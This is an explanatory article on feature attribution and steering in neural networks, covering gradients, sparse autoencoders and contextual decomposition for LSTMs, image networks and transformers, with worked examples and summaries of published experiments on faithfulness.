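# Feature attribution in neural networks and its use in steering predictions

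## What is feature attribution, and what is steering?

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a neural network's output. Each method gives every feature a number, its attribution, which estimates how much that feature contributed to a given output. A feature can be part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, or a quantity that the network computes internally. Steering is the practice of changing a network's output by changing chosen features, usually internal ones, while the network runs. Attribution can help with steering because knowing which features drove a bad prediction gives an engineer some idea of where to intervene. How well this works depends on whether a feature's attribution also predicts the effect of changing that feature, which is not guaranteed in most networks.

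### From input to logits

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. The first layer receives brightness values for an image or, for text, one vector (an ordered list of numbers) per token (a word or part of one). In the simplest design, each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to z. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The units' outputs are called the layer's activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with the input.

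The last layer produces logits, the raw scores for each class or, in a language model, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Researchers often measure the difference between two logits instead of a probability. For example, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) measured sentiment in the language model GPT-2 Small as the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

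The gradient of an output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes when that activation moves a tiny amount and the rest of its layer stays fixed. If a logit has a gradient of 3 with respect to some activation, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the chain-rule calculation as multiplying the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along each path from the activation to the output, then adding the products. A single backward pass computes the gradients for all activations at once, so the calculation takes little compute.

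Most experiments in this field use one of three network types. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, slides small grids of weights across the picture, so the same edge detector applies at every position. Later layers combine edges into larger shapes. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory forward. Its gates, which are activations between 0 and 1 that multiply other activations, control how much of the memory is kept, how much new information is added and how much of the memory reaches the output.

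The transformer is the design behind today's large language models. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. An attention block adds information from other positions, and then a feed-forward block adds the result of a computation on that position alone. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and manipulating the internal parts of language models, writes these updates as x + attention(x) and then x + feed-forward(x), leaving out normalisation. The final vector is therefore a sum of pieces, which makes it natural to ask how much each piece contributed, or to add a new one.

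### Scores and interventions

A feature's contribution can only be defined relative to a baseline, which represents the feature's absence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices: all zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training set, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. Most methods it covers are designed to satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline. Completeness determines this total but not how to divide it among the features.

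To ablate a feature, an experimenter replaces its activation with a baseline value, such as zero or its average, runs the network again and records how the output changes. The drop in the output can serve as the feature's attribution, but measuring it requires one run per feature. Estimating the drop from the gradient takes much less computation. For a small change Δ in an activation a, the output changes by roughly the gradient times Δ. Setting the feature to zero means Δ = −a, so the estimated drop in the output is the activation times the gradient. One forward and one backward pass are enough to compute this activation × gradient score for every internal feature. The score is an extrapolation, because removing a feature is usually not a small change.

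Steering uses the same techniques as attribution. One form rescales a feature, replacing its activation a with k·a, where k above 1 amplifies it, k between 0 and 1 weakens it and k = 0 ablates it. The other form adds a steering vector v to a vector of activations h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out that ablation for diagnosis and for control are mechanically similar and differ only in purpose. Researchers can zero a neuron to learn whether it matters to a behaviour, or to suppress that behaviour.

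Attributions also differ in scope. A score for one prediction concerns a single input, while a score for a whole dataset averages many of those, and the way of averaging matters. Suppose a network reads "unpredictable" as praise in film reviews and as a complaint in car reviews, with attributions of +2 and −2. The signed average is 0 and the average of the absolute values is 2. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses both averages for exactly this reason: the signed one plays down features whose role varies, and the absolute one picks out the most active features whatever their direction. *φ-Table* (2025) describes the absolute version as the common practice for SHAP, a widely used attribution method. Such a ranking can identify influential features, but it gives no hint of which way to push them. (The literature is not consistent about the words. "Local"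 and "global" usually mean one prediction and a whole dataset, but Ancona and colleagues use "local" for the effect of tiny changes and "global" for contributions measured against a baseline.)

Feature attribution can score input features, such as pixels and words, or internal features, such as neurons and attention blocks. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers score both kinds with the same few tools: perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. One practical difference is that everyone can see what an input word is, whereas an internal feature must first be defined.

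### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons make poor internal features because many of them respond to unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a neuron that can be active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction (a particular pattern across many neurons) instead of its own neuron. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to recover these directions while the original model stays frozen.

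The SAE works in two steps. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a much longer list of feature activations a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Here fⱼ is the decoder direction of feature j, which is the same for every input, and aⱼ measures how strongly the feature is present in the current input. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total size of the feature activations. With a heavier penalty, fewer features are active and they are easier to interpret, but the reconstruction is worse. An SAE typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the vector has dimensions, according to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues. The SAE in Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiments has 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small.

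The difference between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. If an experimenter edits one feature activation and feeds the rebuilt vector back into the model, the output changes partly because of the edit and partly because of this error. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore compare the edited run with one that encodes and decodes without any edit.

Another way to handle the reconstruction error is to edit x directly. Since x̂ is a sum, raising aⱼ by Δ shifts it by exactly Δ·fⱼ, so one can add Δ·fⱼ to the original x and leave the error unchanged. Doubling an SAE feature therefore amounts to adding the vector aⱼfⱼ. When a feature is inactive, however, aⱼ is zero and doubling it does nothing, but adding its direction still has an effect.

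### A linear sentiment score

In a linear model, a feature's contribution and its effect are the same. For example, suppose a toy classifier scores a film review by counting three words, multiplying each count by a weight and adding the results to a constant of 0.3. A positive score means a favourable review. One review contains "moving" twice, "slow" once and "plot" once.

| Word | Count | Weight | Contribution | Score if removed | Score if doubled |
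|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| slow | 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| plot | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The score is 0.3 + 3.0 − 1.0 + 0.2 = 2.5. Against a baseline of zero, the contributions add up to 2.2, which is the score minus the constant, so completeness holds. Removing "moving" lowers the score by its contribution, 3.0, and turns the verdict negative. Doubling its value raises the score by 3.0. In general, multiplying a feature's value x by k changes the score by (k − 1)·w·x, which is k − 1 times the feature's contribution. This change doesn't depend on the other words, so the effects of several changes add.

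The same holds for any other baseline x′. The contribution becomes w·(x − x′), and multiplying the feature's distance from the baseline by k changes the score by k − 1 times that contribution. Xie and Al-Moubayed use this as a sanity check. On a linear classifier, three attribution methods that ordinarily disagree all reduce to this expression.

Even here, a feature's contribution tells us only the effect of rescaling the feature, while the effect of adding a set amount to it depends on its weight. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. With 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the contributions are 105,000 and 10,000 dollars, so the first investment accounts for most of the total. But an additional dollar adds 10 dollars to the prediction if it goes into the second investment and only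 1.05 dollars if it goes into the first. Steering can either rescale features or add a set amount to them, so an engineer who ranks features by contribution and then adds the same amount to each may have picked the wrong ones.

The choice of output matters too. If the sentiment model converts its score to a probability with the standard logistic curve, the review starts at 92 per cent favourable. Removing "moving" lowers this to 38 per cent, while doubling "moving" raises it only to 99.6 per cent. The same 3.0-point change in score therefore shifts the probability by 55 percentage points in one direction and about 7 in the other. Working with logits avoids this final nonlinearity, but a deep network has many more before it reaches the logits.

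### Where the linear picture breaks

Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) call the coefficients of a linear regression the ideal form of an interpretable feature effect, and note that the coefficients of non-linear models cannot be interpreted the same way. Two problems arise with non-linear models, and very small functions are enough to show both.

When features interact, attribution scores can understate the effect of changing one of them. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁·x₂ with both inputs equal to 1, which gives an output of 1. With a baseline of zero, two standard methods give each feature a score of one half. But removing either feature reduces the output to 0, and doubling either one raises it to 2, so each score is half the size of either change. Scoring each feature at 1 would match these changes, but the scores would then sum to 2 for an output of 1.

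With a different baseline, (1, 0), integrated gradients, one of those two methods, assigns all the credit to x₂ and none to x₁, because x₁ already has its final value at the baseline. The attribution is correct for that comparison, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what happens when x₁ goes to zero. Products are common in neural networks. Every LSTM gate multiplies one activation by another, and attention in a transformer multiplies attention scores by information from other tokens.

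Responses can also saturate. A post on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, uses the function min(x, 5), which grows with x up to 5 and then stays flat. At x = 8, with a baseline of 0, completeness requires an attribution of 5. The linear rule then predicts that doubling x raises the output by 5 and halving x lowers it by 2.5. Doubling x actually leaves the output unchanged, and halving x lowers it by 1. The gradient at x = 8 is zero, so a gradient-based score for the feature is also zero, even though removing the feature would lower the output by 5.

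The post reports the same pattern in Inception, an image classifier that recognised a fireboat with a probability of 0.999961. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values and summing over the whole image accounted for only 0.000046 of that. When the researchers gradually brightened the picture from black, the prediction levelled off once the picture reached about a fifth of its full brightness, so the gradient at the actual image was almost zero.

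No other formula of the same kind removes the difficulty entirely. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study match the effect of removing every possible subset of features only if the model behaves linearly. Three features can be removed in seven combinations, but an attribution supplies only three numbers. Three are enough in a linear model because the effects add. Once features interact, the effects of removing the other four combinations need not equal the sums of the individual scores. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat the effect of an intervention as a separate quantity from an attribution, and regard conflating the two as a major source of misinterpretation. One partial remedy is to score a group of features as a unit instead of summing its members' scores, as contextual decomposition does for a phrase such as "not good".

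## How does contextual decomposition score words and phrases?

Contextual decomposition (CD) scores any word or run of neighbouring words in a text that an LSTM has classified. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) designed it for trained LSTMs in *Beyond Word Importance*. Without changing the network, the method repeats the forward pass but keeps each activation as a sum of two parts. The relevant part, β, comes from the chosen phrase alone, and the irrelevant part, γ, is everything else. The phrase's score is β's contribution to the final logits.

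An earlier method, cell decomposition, scored only single words. Murdoch (2019), in *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, describes using these scores to collect typical phrases, which a simple classifier then searched for in new reviews. The classifier counted "gets the job done" as positive, so it misclassified a review that went on to call the film a sleepy afternoon rental. The LSTM classified the same review correctly, so it had learned something about how phrases combine that a list could not capture.

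### Splitting the memory

At each word, an LSTM computes a forget gate, an input gate, an output gate and a candidate update to its memory. Each of the four starts from a sum, Wx + Vh + b, with its own W, V and b. Here x is the current word's vector, h is the hidden state left by the previous words, and b is a bias, a constant that training has fixed. The gates pass the sum through a sigmoid function, which returns a value between 0 and 1. The candidate passes it through tanh, which returns a value between −1 and 1. The network then updates its memory c and its hidden state h, multiplying entry by entry:

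c = forget gate × previous c + input gate × candidate

h = output gate × tanh(c)

CD writes the hidden state as h = β + γ and the memory as c = βᶜ + γᶜ, with all four parts at zero before the first word. The sum inside each gate is easy to split because V(β + γ) = Vβ + Vγ. CD adds the current word's term, Wx, to the phrase's part if the word belongs to the phrase and to the other part if it doesn't. Every gate then has three terms: one from the phrase, one from the rest of the text, and the bias. (This grouping follows Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*. Murdoch, Liu and Yu keep Wx as a separate fourth term.) CD must then carry the split through the nonlinear functions and the multiplications.

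### Sharing out a tanh

The tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. For inputs of 1 and −2, the separate values add up to −0.202, while tanh(1 − 2) is −0.762. CD therefore adds the terms one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages the changes over every possible order. With two terms, the share of y₁ is

L(y₁) = ½[tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

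If y₁ = 1 and y₂ = −2, adding the 1 first raises the output from 0 to 0.762. Adding it second raises the output from −0.964 to −0.762, a gain of only 0.202, because tanh is nearly flat at −2. The share of the 1 is the average of these two gains, 0.482. The same calculation gives the −2 a share of −1.244, and the two shares sum to the full output, −0.762. The second share is outside the range of tanh, so a share need not be a value that the network could produce.

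Averaging over orders in this way gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Murdoch and colleagues use the same procedure for the sigmoid. When one of the terms is a bias, however, they always add it first because this improved their results. For example, a tanh given a bias of 1 and an input of 1 returns 0.964. Averaging over both orders gives each of them 0.482. Adding the bias first gives the bias 0.762 and the input only 0.202.

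### Sorting the products

Once the gates and the candidate are sums of shares, their products expand like any product of brackets. Suppose that the input gate is 0.7, of which 0.3 comes from the phrase and 0.4 from the rest, and that the candidate is −0.4, made up of 0.5 from the phrase and −0.9 from the rest. Then

(0.3 + 0.4)(0.5 − 0.9) = 0.15 − 0.27 + 0.20 − 0.36 = −0.28

Only the first term, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, involves the phrase alone, so it goes into β. The other three go into γ and sum to −0.43. The phrase's part is positive even though the whole product is negative.

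Biases belong neither to the phrase nor to the words outside it. A product of a phrase term and a bias counts as phrase-only. Products of two biases go into γ, as does any product with a factor from outside the phrase. Jumelet and colleagues count 15 products in the expanded memory update, five of them phrase-only. Two come from the forget gate, whose phrase share and bias share each multiply βᶜ. The other three come from multiplying the input gate by the candidate: phrase times phrase, phrase times bias, and bias times phrase.

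Every word after the phrase counts as outside it. From then on, β retains only the memory that the phrase's own terms and the forget gate's bias preserve. Any contribution later words make to preserving that memory goes into γ.

For the hidden state, CD splits tanh(c) into the shares of βᶜ and γᶜ and multiplies both by the output gate. Murdoch and colleagues leave the output gate whole because they found that splitting it did not improve the results. A gate computed from the entire text so far therefore scales the phrase's part at every step.

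After the last word, the network computes its logits as Wh, where W now stands for the weights of the output layer. Since h = β + γ, the logits are Wβ + Wγ. The phrase's score is Wβ, which has one number per class. With two classes, Murdoch and colleagues report the difference between the two numbers. Each phrase requires its own pass through the text, so scoring every word of a 20-word sentence takes 20 passes.

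### What a phrase score can show

Murdoch and colleagues' main example is a fragment of a restaurant review, "used to be my favorite". The fragment is negative, but "favorite" is a strongly positive word, with a weight in the 93rd percentile in a logistic regression (a linear classifier that gives each word one weight). The four older methods they tried all scored "favorite" in this fragment as neutral or very negative. CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

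A list of word scores has nowhere to record such a reversal. If the scores must add up to a negative total, some word has to carry the negative amount, and "favorite" may end up with part of it. CD scores the fragment, "my favorite" and "used to be" in separate passes, and nothing forces the scores of the parts to add up to the score of the whole. The gap between them measures the interaction:

interaction = score of the whole − score of the first part − score of the second part

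Suppose that "the rest" in the gate example is a single other word. That word alone scores 0.4 × −0.9 = −0.36, and the two words together score the full −0.28. Subtracting their separate scores, 0.15 and −0.36, from −0.28 leaves an interaction of −0.07, which is the sum of the two mixed terms, −0.27 and 0.20.

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, used this subtraction to measure how far an LSTM treats two words as a unit. They divided the length of the interaction vector in the hidden state by the length of the pair's joint β. In a language model trained on Wikipedia text, the measure was generally lower for words farther apart in the sentence's grammatical tree, even among pairs separated by the same number of words.

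### The 2018 experiments

Murdoch and colleagues trained one LSTM on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film reviews in which people have labelled every phrase as well as every review, and another on Yelp reviews. The first reached 87.2 per cent accuracy and the second 95.4 per cent. The researchers began by comparing each word's score with its weight in a logistic regression trained on the same data. They reasoned that these weights are a generally accepted measure of a word's importance when the linear model is accurate enough. The logistic regression reached 83.2 per cent accuracy on the film reviews.

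| Method | Correlation, film reviews | Correlation, Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Leave one out | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.76 | 0.52 |

Leave-one-out ablates each word by setting its vector to zero. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. CD came first on the film reviews by a small margin and second on Yelp, behind the older cell decomposition. With one trained network per dataset, a difference of 0.03 or 0.04 is weak evidence for either method, but the results do show that CD is competitive on single words, where it has no special advantage.

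The methods differed more clearly in the phrase experiments. In the first, the researchers searched the Yelp reviews for phrases of up to five words that were strongly positive or negative but contained a part with strongly opposite sentiment, such as "used to be my favorite". They then compared the scores each method gave to the positive and negative parts that opposed their phrases. The two distributions were nearly identical for each of the older methods but clearly separate for CD.

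Murdoch and colleagues also searched for longer passages, between a third and two thirds of a film review, whose human label was the opposite of the review's. One such review praises an actress at length and then complains about her choices of role. Integrated gradients gave 87 per cent of the positive passages a negative score. The researchers compared methods using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are not separated in the expected direction and 1 when they do not overlap. CD scored 0.74, gradient × input 0.61, leave one out 0.58, integrated gradients 0.33 and cell decomposition 0. Gradient × input and leave one out had been among the weakest methods on single words.

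To test negation, the researchers collected phrases of fewer than ten words that began with a negation, such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". They calculated each phrase's interaction score by subtracting the scores of the negation and of the negated words from the score of the whole phrase. The scores for negations that turned criticism into praise were clearly separate from the scores for those that did the reverse, and both lay towards the outer edges of the distribution of all interactions. Leave-one-out, the only other method compared that can produce an interaction score, gave many negations of both kinds scores near zero.

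CD also yields a vector for each phrase, since β is a vector until the output layer turns it into a score. Murdoch and colleagues averaged these vectors over the data and looked up their nearest neighbours. For the interaction in "not bad", they found "never dull" and "never fails", and for the one in "not entertaining", they found "not funny" and "not engaging". They present these examples as anecdotal evidence.

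### Which interactions belong to the phrase?

β and γ add up to the real activations at every layer, and Saphra and Lopez measured an average discrepancy at the logits of less than one part in 100,000. But they point out that this figure doesn't measure a second source of error, which is how credit is divided between the phrase and its interactions with other words. Any division would pass the same check, including one that assigned everything to γ.

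In the gate example, CD gives the phrase 0.15 because it assigns both mixed terms to the rest. Removing the phrase's terms would leave 0.4 × −0.9 = −0.36, so the phrase's presence raises the product by 0.08, which includes both mixed terms. Both numbers are correct, but 0.15 measures the phrase's effect by itself, while 0.08 also counts its interaction with the rest. The second is closer to what someone planning an intervention needs to know.

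CD does not fully isolate a phrase from the words around it either. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* that the formula for dividing up an activation function's output includes γ, so those words affect the phrase's β. In the earlier tanh example, an input of 1 gets a share of 0.762 by itself, 0.482 next to −2, and 0.396 next to +2.

Jin and colleagues regard this dependence on context as a defect, because the extra score from combining two phrases is only meaningful if each phrase has a score independent of its context. Their modified method samples many other contexts from a language model and averages the phrase's contribution over them. The resulting score describes the phrase's general effect in this network. Someone who wants to know why the network misjudged one sentence might reasonably prefer a score that depends on that sentence.

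Jumelet and colleagues generalised contextual decomposition so that the researcher can choose which interactions go into β, and used it to study a two-layer LSTM language model. They argued for including more interactions than the original rule does. In "The boys near the car greet", the plural form of "greet" depends on "boys", but the network uses the words in between to predict when a verb is due. The original rule puts the interaction between "boys" and those words into γ, so the subject loses credit for information that it supplied.

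Their default set therefore adds products in which the phrase supplies the content and outside words supply only the gate. Outside content that passes through a gate opened by the phrase stays in γ. In the gate example, this moves 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 into β and raises the phrase's part from 0.15 to 0.35. Jumelet and colleagues also count products of two biases as the phrase's own while the network is processing the phrase, split the output gate, and average over all orders of adding the terms instead of always adding the bias first.

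They then tested which verb form the model would prefer if only some of the terms reached the output. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the preferred form was correct.

| Subject of the sentence | Full model | Subject's part | Gate biases only | Subject's part without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| Plural | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| Singular, with a plural noun before the verb | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
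| Plural, with a singular noun before the verb | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |

The biases alone almost always favour a singular verb, while a preference for a plural verb depends on evidence from the subject. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that singular is the model's default, encoded in its weights. The plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common as the singular ones in the training text, so simple frequency doesn't explain the default. They found a similar default for "he" over "she". When a sentence mentioned two people in stereotypically female jobs, the full model still preferred "he" in 84.6 per cent of cases. An attribution method that scores only input words could not represent such a default, because no word is responsible for it.

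The same study shows how much the choice of convention can change the scores. Jumelet and colleagues initially followed the 2018 practice of adding the bias first, and noticed its effect only after peer review. For simple sentences with a singular subject, the subject's part without biases picked the right verb in 7.7 per cent of cases under that practice, against 69.7 per cent with all orders. The subject's own contribution therefore seems to favour the wrong verb under the first convention, but usually the right one under the second. Under both conventions, singular sentences relied on the biases more than plural ones did. Comparisons within one convention seem safer than any single score.

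### Does agreement show faithfulness?

The 2018 experiments test whether CD's scores resemble a logistic regression's weights or people's judgements of sentiment. This differs from testing faithfulness, which is whether the scores reflect what the LSTM computes. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) call the comparison with a linear model inadequate because that model ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use. A method that ignored the LSTM and returned the logistic regression's weights would get a correlation of 1.

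Human phrase labels have a similar weakness, since they also ignore the rest of the sentence. A label reflects what the phrase means to a reader, but the network may use the phrase differently in that position. For example, after reading "used to be", the LSTM may process "favorite" in a way that makes its prediction more negative. A negative score for "favorite" would then be faithful to the network, and the older methods would be right to give it.

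Jin and colleagues repeated both kinds of comparison with a different LSTM trained on the film reviews. CD's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the linear weights and 0.47 with human phrase scores. Feeding the word or phrase to the network with no surrounding text, and taking the output as its score, gave correlations of 0.68 and 0.56. Since a method that ignores the rest of the sentence does better, high agreement can't be evidence that CD has traced the computation inside a full sentence.

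A stronger test requires a task whose right answer is known. Singh, Ha and Yu, from the Berkeley group behind CD, recommend such simulations in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021). Arras, Osman and colleagues had already run one, training LSTMs with a single hidden unit to read a sequence of numbers and either add or subtract two that were marked by their position in the input vector. If the scores are faithful, a number's score should increase with its value when it is added and decrease with its value when it is subtracted.

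On addition, CD was almost perfect, with correlations above 0.999 for both numbers. On subtraction, the correlations should have been close to 1 and −1, but CD's averaged −0.26 and −0.50 over 50 trained networks, and it gave the two relevant numbers only about half of the total attribution. Gradient × input got 0.98 and −0.99. Unlike addition, subtraction requires the network to keep track of which number came first, which it does with its gates. Arras and colleagues suspect that the gates saturate, which would make CD's way of dividing up their activations inaccurate.

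CD did much better when the same researchers deleted words from film reviews. They removed up to three words per sentence and measured the change in accuracy on a scale where random deletion scores 0 and a brute-force method, which tries removing each word, scores 100. Deleting the words that CD ranked as most supportive of a correct prediction scored 92. In sentences that the network had misclassified, deleting the words that CD ranked as most opposed to the right answer scored 36. The best variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score backwards through the network, scored 97 and 49 on the same two tests. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, extended the test to five words and again found that CD identified supportive words about as well as the best methods.

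CD can therefore pick out influential words in a sentiment classifier and still fail on a one-unit network that subtracts. Both tests also concern single inputs, whereas the case for CD rests on phrases and interactions. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) compared interaction methods on models trained to perfection on artificial languages with known grammars. Some of the methods recovered the grammatical rules, but only under specific configurations. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) leaves open how such a guarantee could carry over to natural languages.

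## How does contextual decomposition work in image networks and transformers?

The LSTM rules cover sigmoids, tanhs and gates, but an image network consists mostly of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling layers. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) extended contextual decomposition to these layers in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*. They treat a network as a chain of layers and give each type of layer a rule for turning the incoming β and γ into outgoing ones. The outgoing β and γ must add up to the layer's real output, so the final β and γ add up to the logits.

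Many rules meet this requirement, and they give different scores, so researchers have had to choose among them, first for image networks and later for the attention blocks of transformers. Much of the criticism of the method concerns those choices.

### Rules for image layers

In a convolutional or fully connected layer, the weighted sum splits exactly into Wβ and Wγ, as it does inside an LSTM gate. The bias belongs to neither part, so Singh and colleagues divide it in proportion to the absolute size of the two:

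new β = Wβ + b × |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

The rest of the bias goes to γ. If Wβ = 3, Wγ = −1 and b = 1, the chosen features get three quarters of the bias. The new β is 3.75 and the new γ is −0.75, which add up to the true output of 3.

Max-pooling shrinks a grid of activations by keeping only the largest one in each small patch. CD finds which position had the largest activation in the real forward pass and keeps the β and γ from that position. For example, if one position has β = 4 and γ = −3, a total of 1, and its neighbour has β = 0 and γ = 2, CD keeps the neighbour's values because their total of 2 is larger. The outgoing β is then 0, so the chosen features lose all the credit they had in that patch.

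For a ReLU, the outgoing β is ReLU(β), which is what the unit would output if the chosen features were its only input. The outgoing remainder is the unit's real output minus ReLU(β). The original CD approach would instead average over both orders of adding the two parts, as it does for a tanh. The table compares these two rules with the effect of removing the chosen features' input to the unit.

| Incoming β, γ | Unit's output | Image rule: new β, γ | Averaged rule: new β, γ | Drop in output from removing β |
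|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 5 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2, −3 | 0 | 2, −2 | 1, −1 | 0 |
| −2, 5 | 3 | 0, 3 | −1, 4 | −2 |

The rules agree when both parts are positive. With β = 2 and γ = −3, the unit is off and would also be off without the chosen features, yet both rules pass a positive β to the next layer. They also pass an equal and opposite γ, so the total is zero. But the image rule applies the next ReLU to β alone, so this credit can reach the logits even though the unit contributed nothing to the prediction.

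With β = −2 and γ = 5, the chosen features lower the unit's output by 2. The image rule gives them 0 because a ReLU never returns a negative number, though they can still end up with a negative score if a later layer has negative weights. The averaged rule gives −1. Its β is always halfway between the image rule's β and the effect of removing the features, so it is closer than the image rule's β to what an intervention would do at that unit.

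Singh and colleagues started with the averaged rule, and a group led by Fréderic Godin independently developed a similar extension. Singh's group abandoned the rule because it worked poorly on deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Dividing the bias made the heat maps less noisy, and changing the ReLU rule stopped the scores from becoming unrealistically large in parts of the picture that should not have mattered. Neither change made much difference on their smaller networks for film reviews and handwritten digits. This evidence consists of a few heat maps that the researchers judged by eye.

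Jin and colleagues found that the rules made a much larger difference for film reviews. They also included the image-network rules and BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once, in their comparison with linear word weights and human phrase ratings. The table gives the correlations.

| Scoring method | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases | BERT, words | BERT, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CD rules | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
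| Image-network rules | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| CD averaged over sampled contexts | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Deletion averaged over sampled contexts | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Such agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, but the differences show how much the results depend on the rules, since every row used the same LSTM. Neither set of rules did well on BERT. The best method on BERT masks the phrase and averages the resulting change in output over many sampled contexts, without examining the network's internals.

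Jin and colleagues also point out that the image-network rules still let a phrase's context influence its score. Although ReLU(β) doesn't involve γ, the division of the bias does. In the earlier example, the chosen features got three quarters of the bias when Wγ, the contribution from their surroundings, was −1. If Wγ were 9 instead, their share would fall to one quarter, even though the features themselves hadn't changed.

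### Building a hierarchy of groups

A 20-word sentence contains 210 runs of neighbouring words, and a photograph contains far more possible patches, so agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), the other half of Singh and colleagues' paper, searches for a small number of groups worth showing to a person. It first scores every word or pixel on its own and selects those with scores near the top. It then extends each selected group by one adjacent word or pixel and ranks the enlarged groups by how much the addition raised the score. The top-ranked groups join the hierarchy and become the starting points for the next round. For text, ACD stops when the hierarchy includes every word. For images, it runs for a set number of rounds and then merges the remaining groups one by one. To reduce computation on ImageNet, Singh and colleagues started from small square patches instead of single pixels.

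They call the rise in score an interaction. Unlike the interaction score for LSTM phrases, it includes the new word's own score, so a strongly positive word can join a group even if the network treats the two as independent.

Singh and colleagues give the example of a film review that an LSTM wrongly classified as positive. ACD correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The score became wrong only when ACD combined the two phrases, which suggests that the network had learned a mistaken interaction between them. In a photograph of a hockey player, the hierarchy for the class "puck" included the player's skates as well as the puck. The puck class stood out from the other leading classes only after these two patches had merged. Singh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a bias in the dataset,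 where pucks and skates tend to appear together.

They then tested ACD on eleven graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning class. For each of three networks, the researchers made a weaker copy by shuffling some of the weights. Accuracy fell from 85.8 to 79.8 per cent on film reviews, from 97.7 to 79.6 per cent on handwritten digits and from 42.8 to 32.3 per cent on ImageNet. Each student saw explanations of two predictions from both versions and had to pick the more accurate network. Each version got exactly one of the two predictions right, so students couldn't identify the better network by counting mistakes. Each student made 36 such choices, spread evenly over the three datasets and four methods: ACD, plain CD, integrated gradients and occlusion, which scores a group of input features by ablating it.

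On the film reviews, the students did better than guessing only with ACD and plain CD. ACD's lead was statistically significant over integrated gradients and occlusion but not over plain CD, so the hierarchy had no clear benefit on this task. On the digits, ACD did about as well as the other methods. On ImageNet, the students beat guessing only with ACD, but its lead over the other methods was not statistically significant (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15).

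The students also ranked the four explanations of a correct prediction by how much each made them trust the network. ACD's average rank on ImageNet was 3.5, where 4 is best. It ranked significantly higher than every other method on ImageNet and the film reviews, but on the digits it ranked significantly higher than only occlusion. An explanation can rank well for trust because it is plausible, even if it isn't faithful. Choosing the better network is a stronger test, since a method that didn't depend on the network would give the same explanation for both versions. However, networks with shuffled weights may fail in ways that ordinary trained networks don't.

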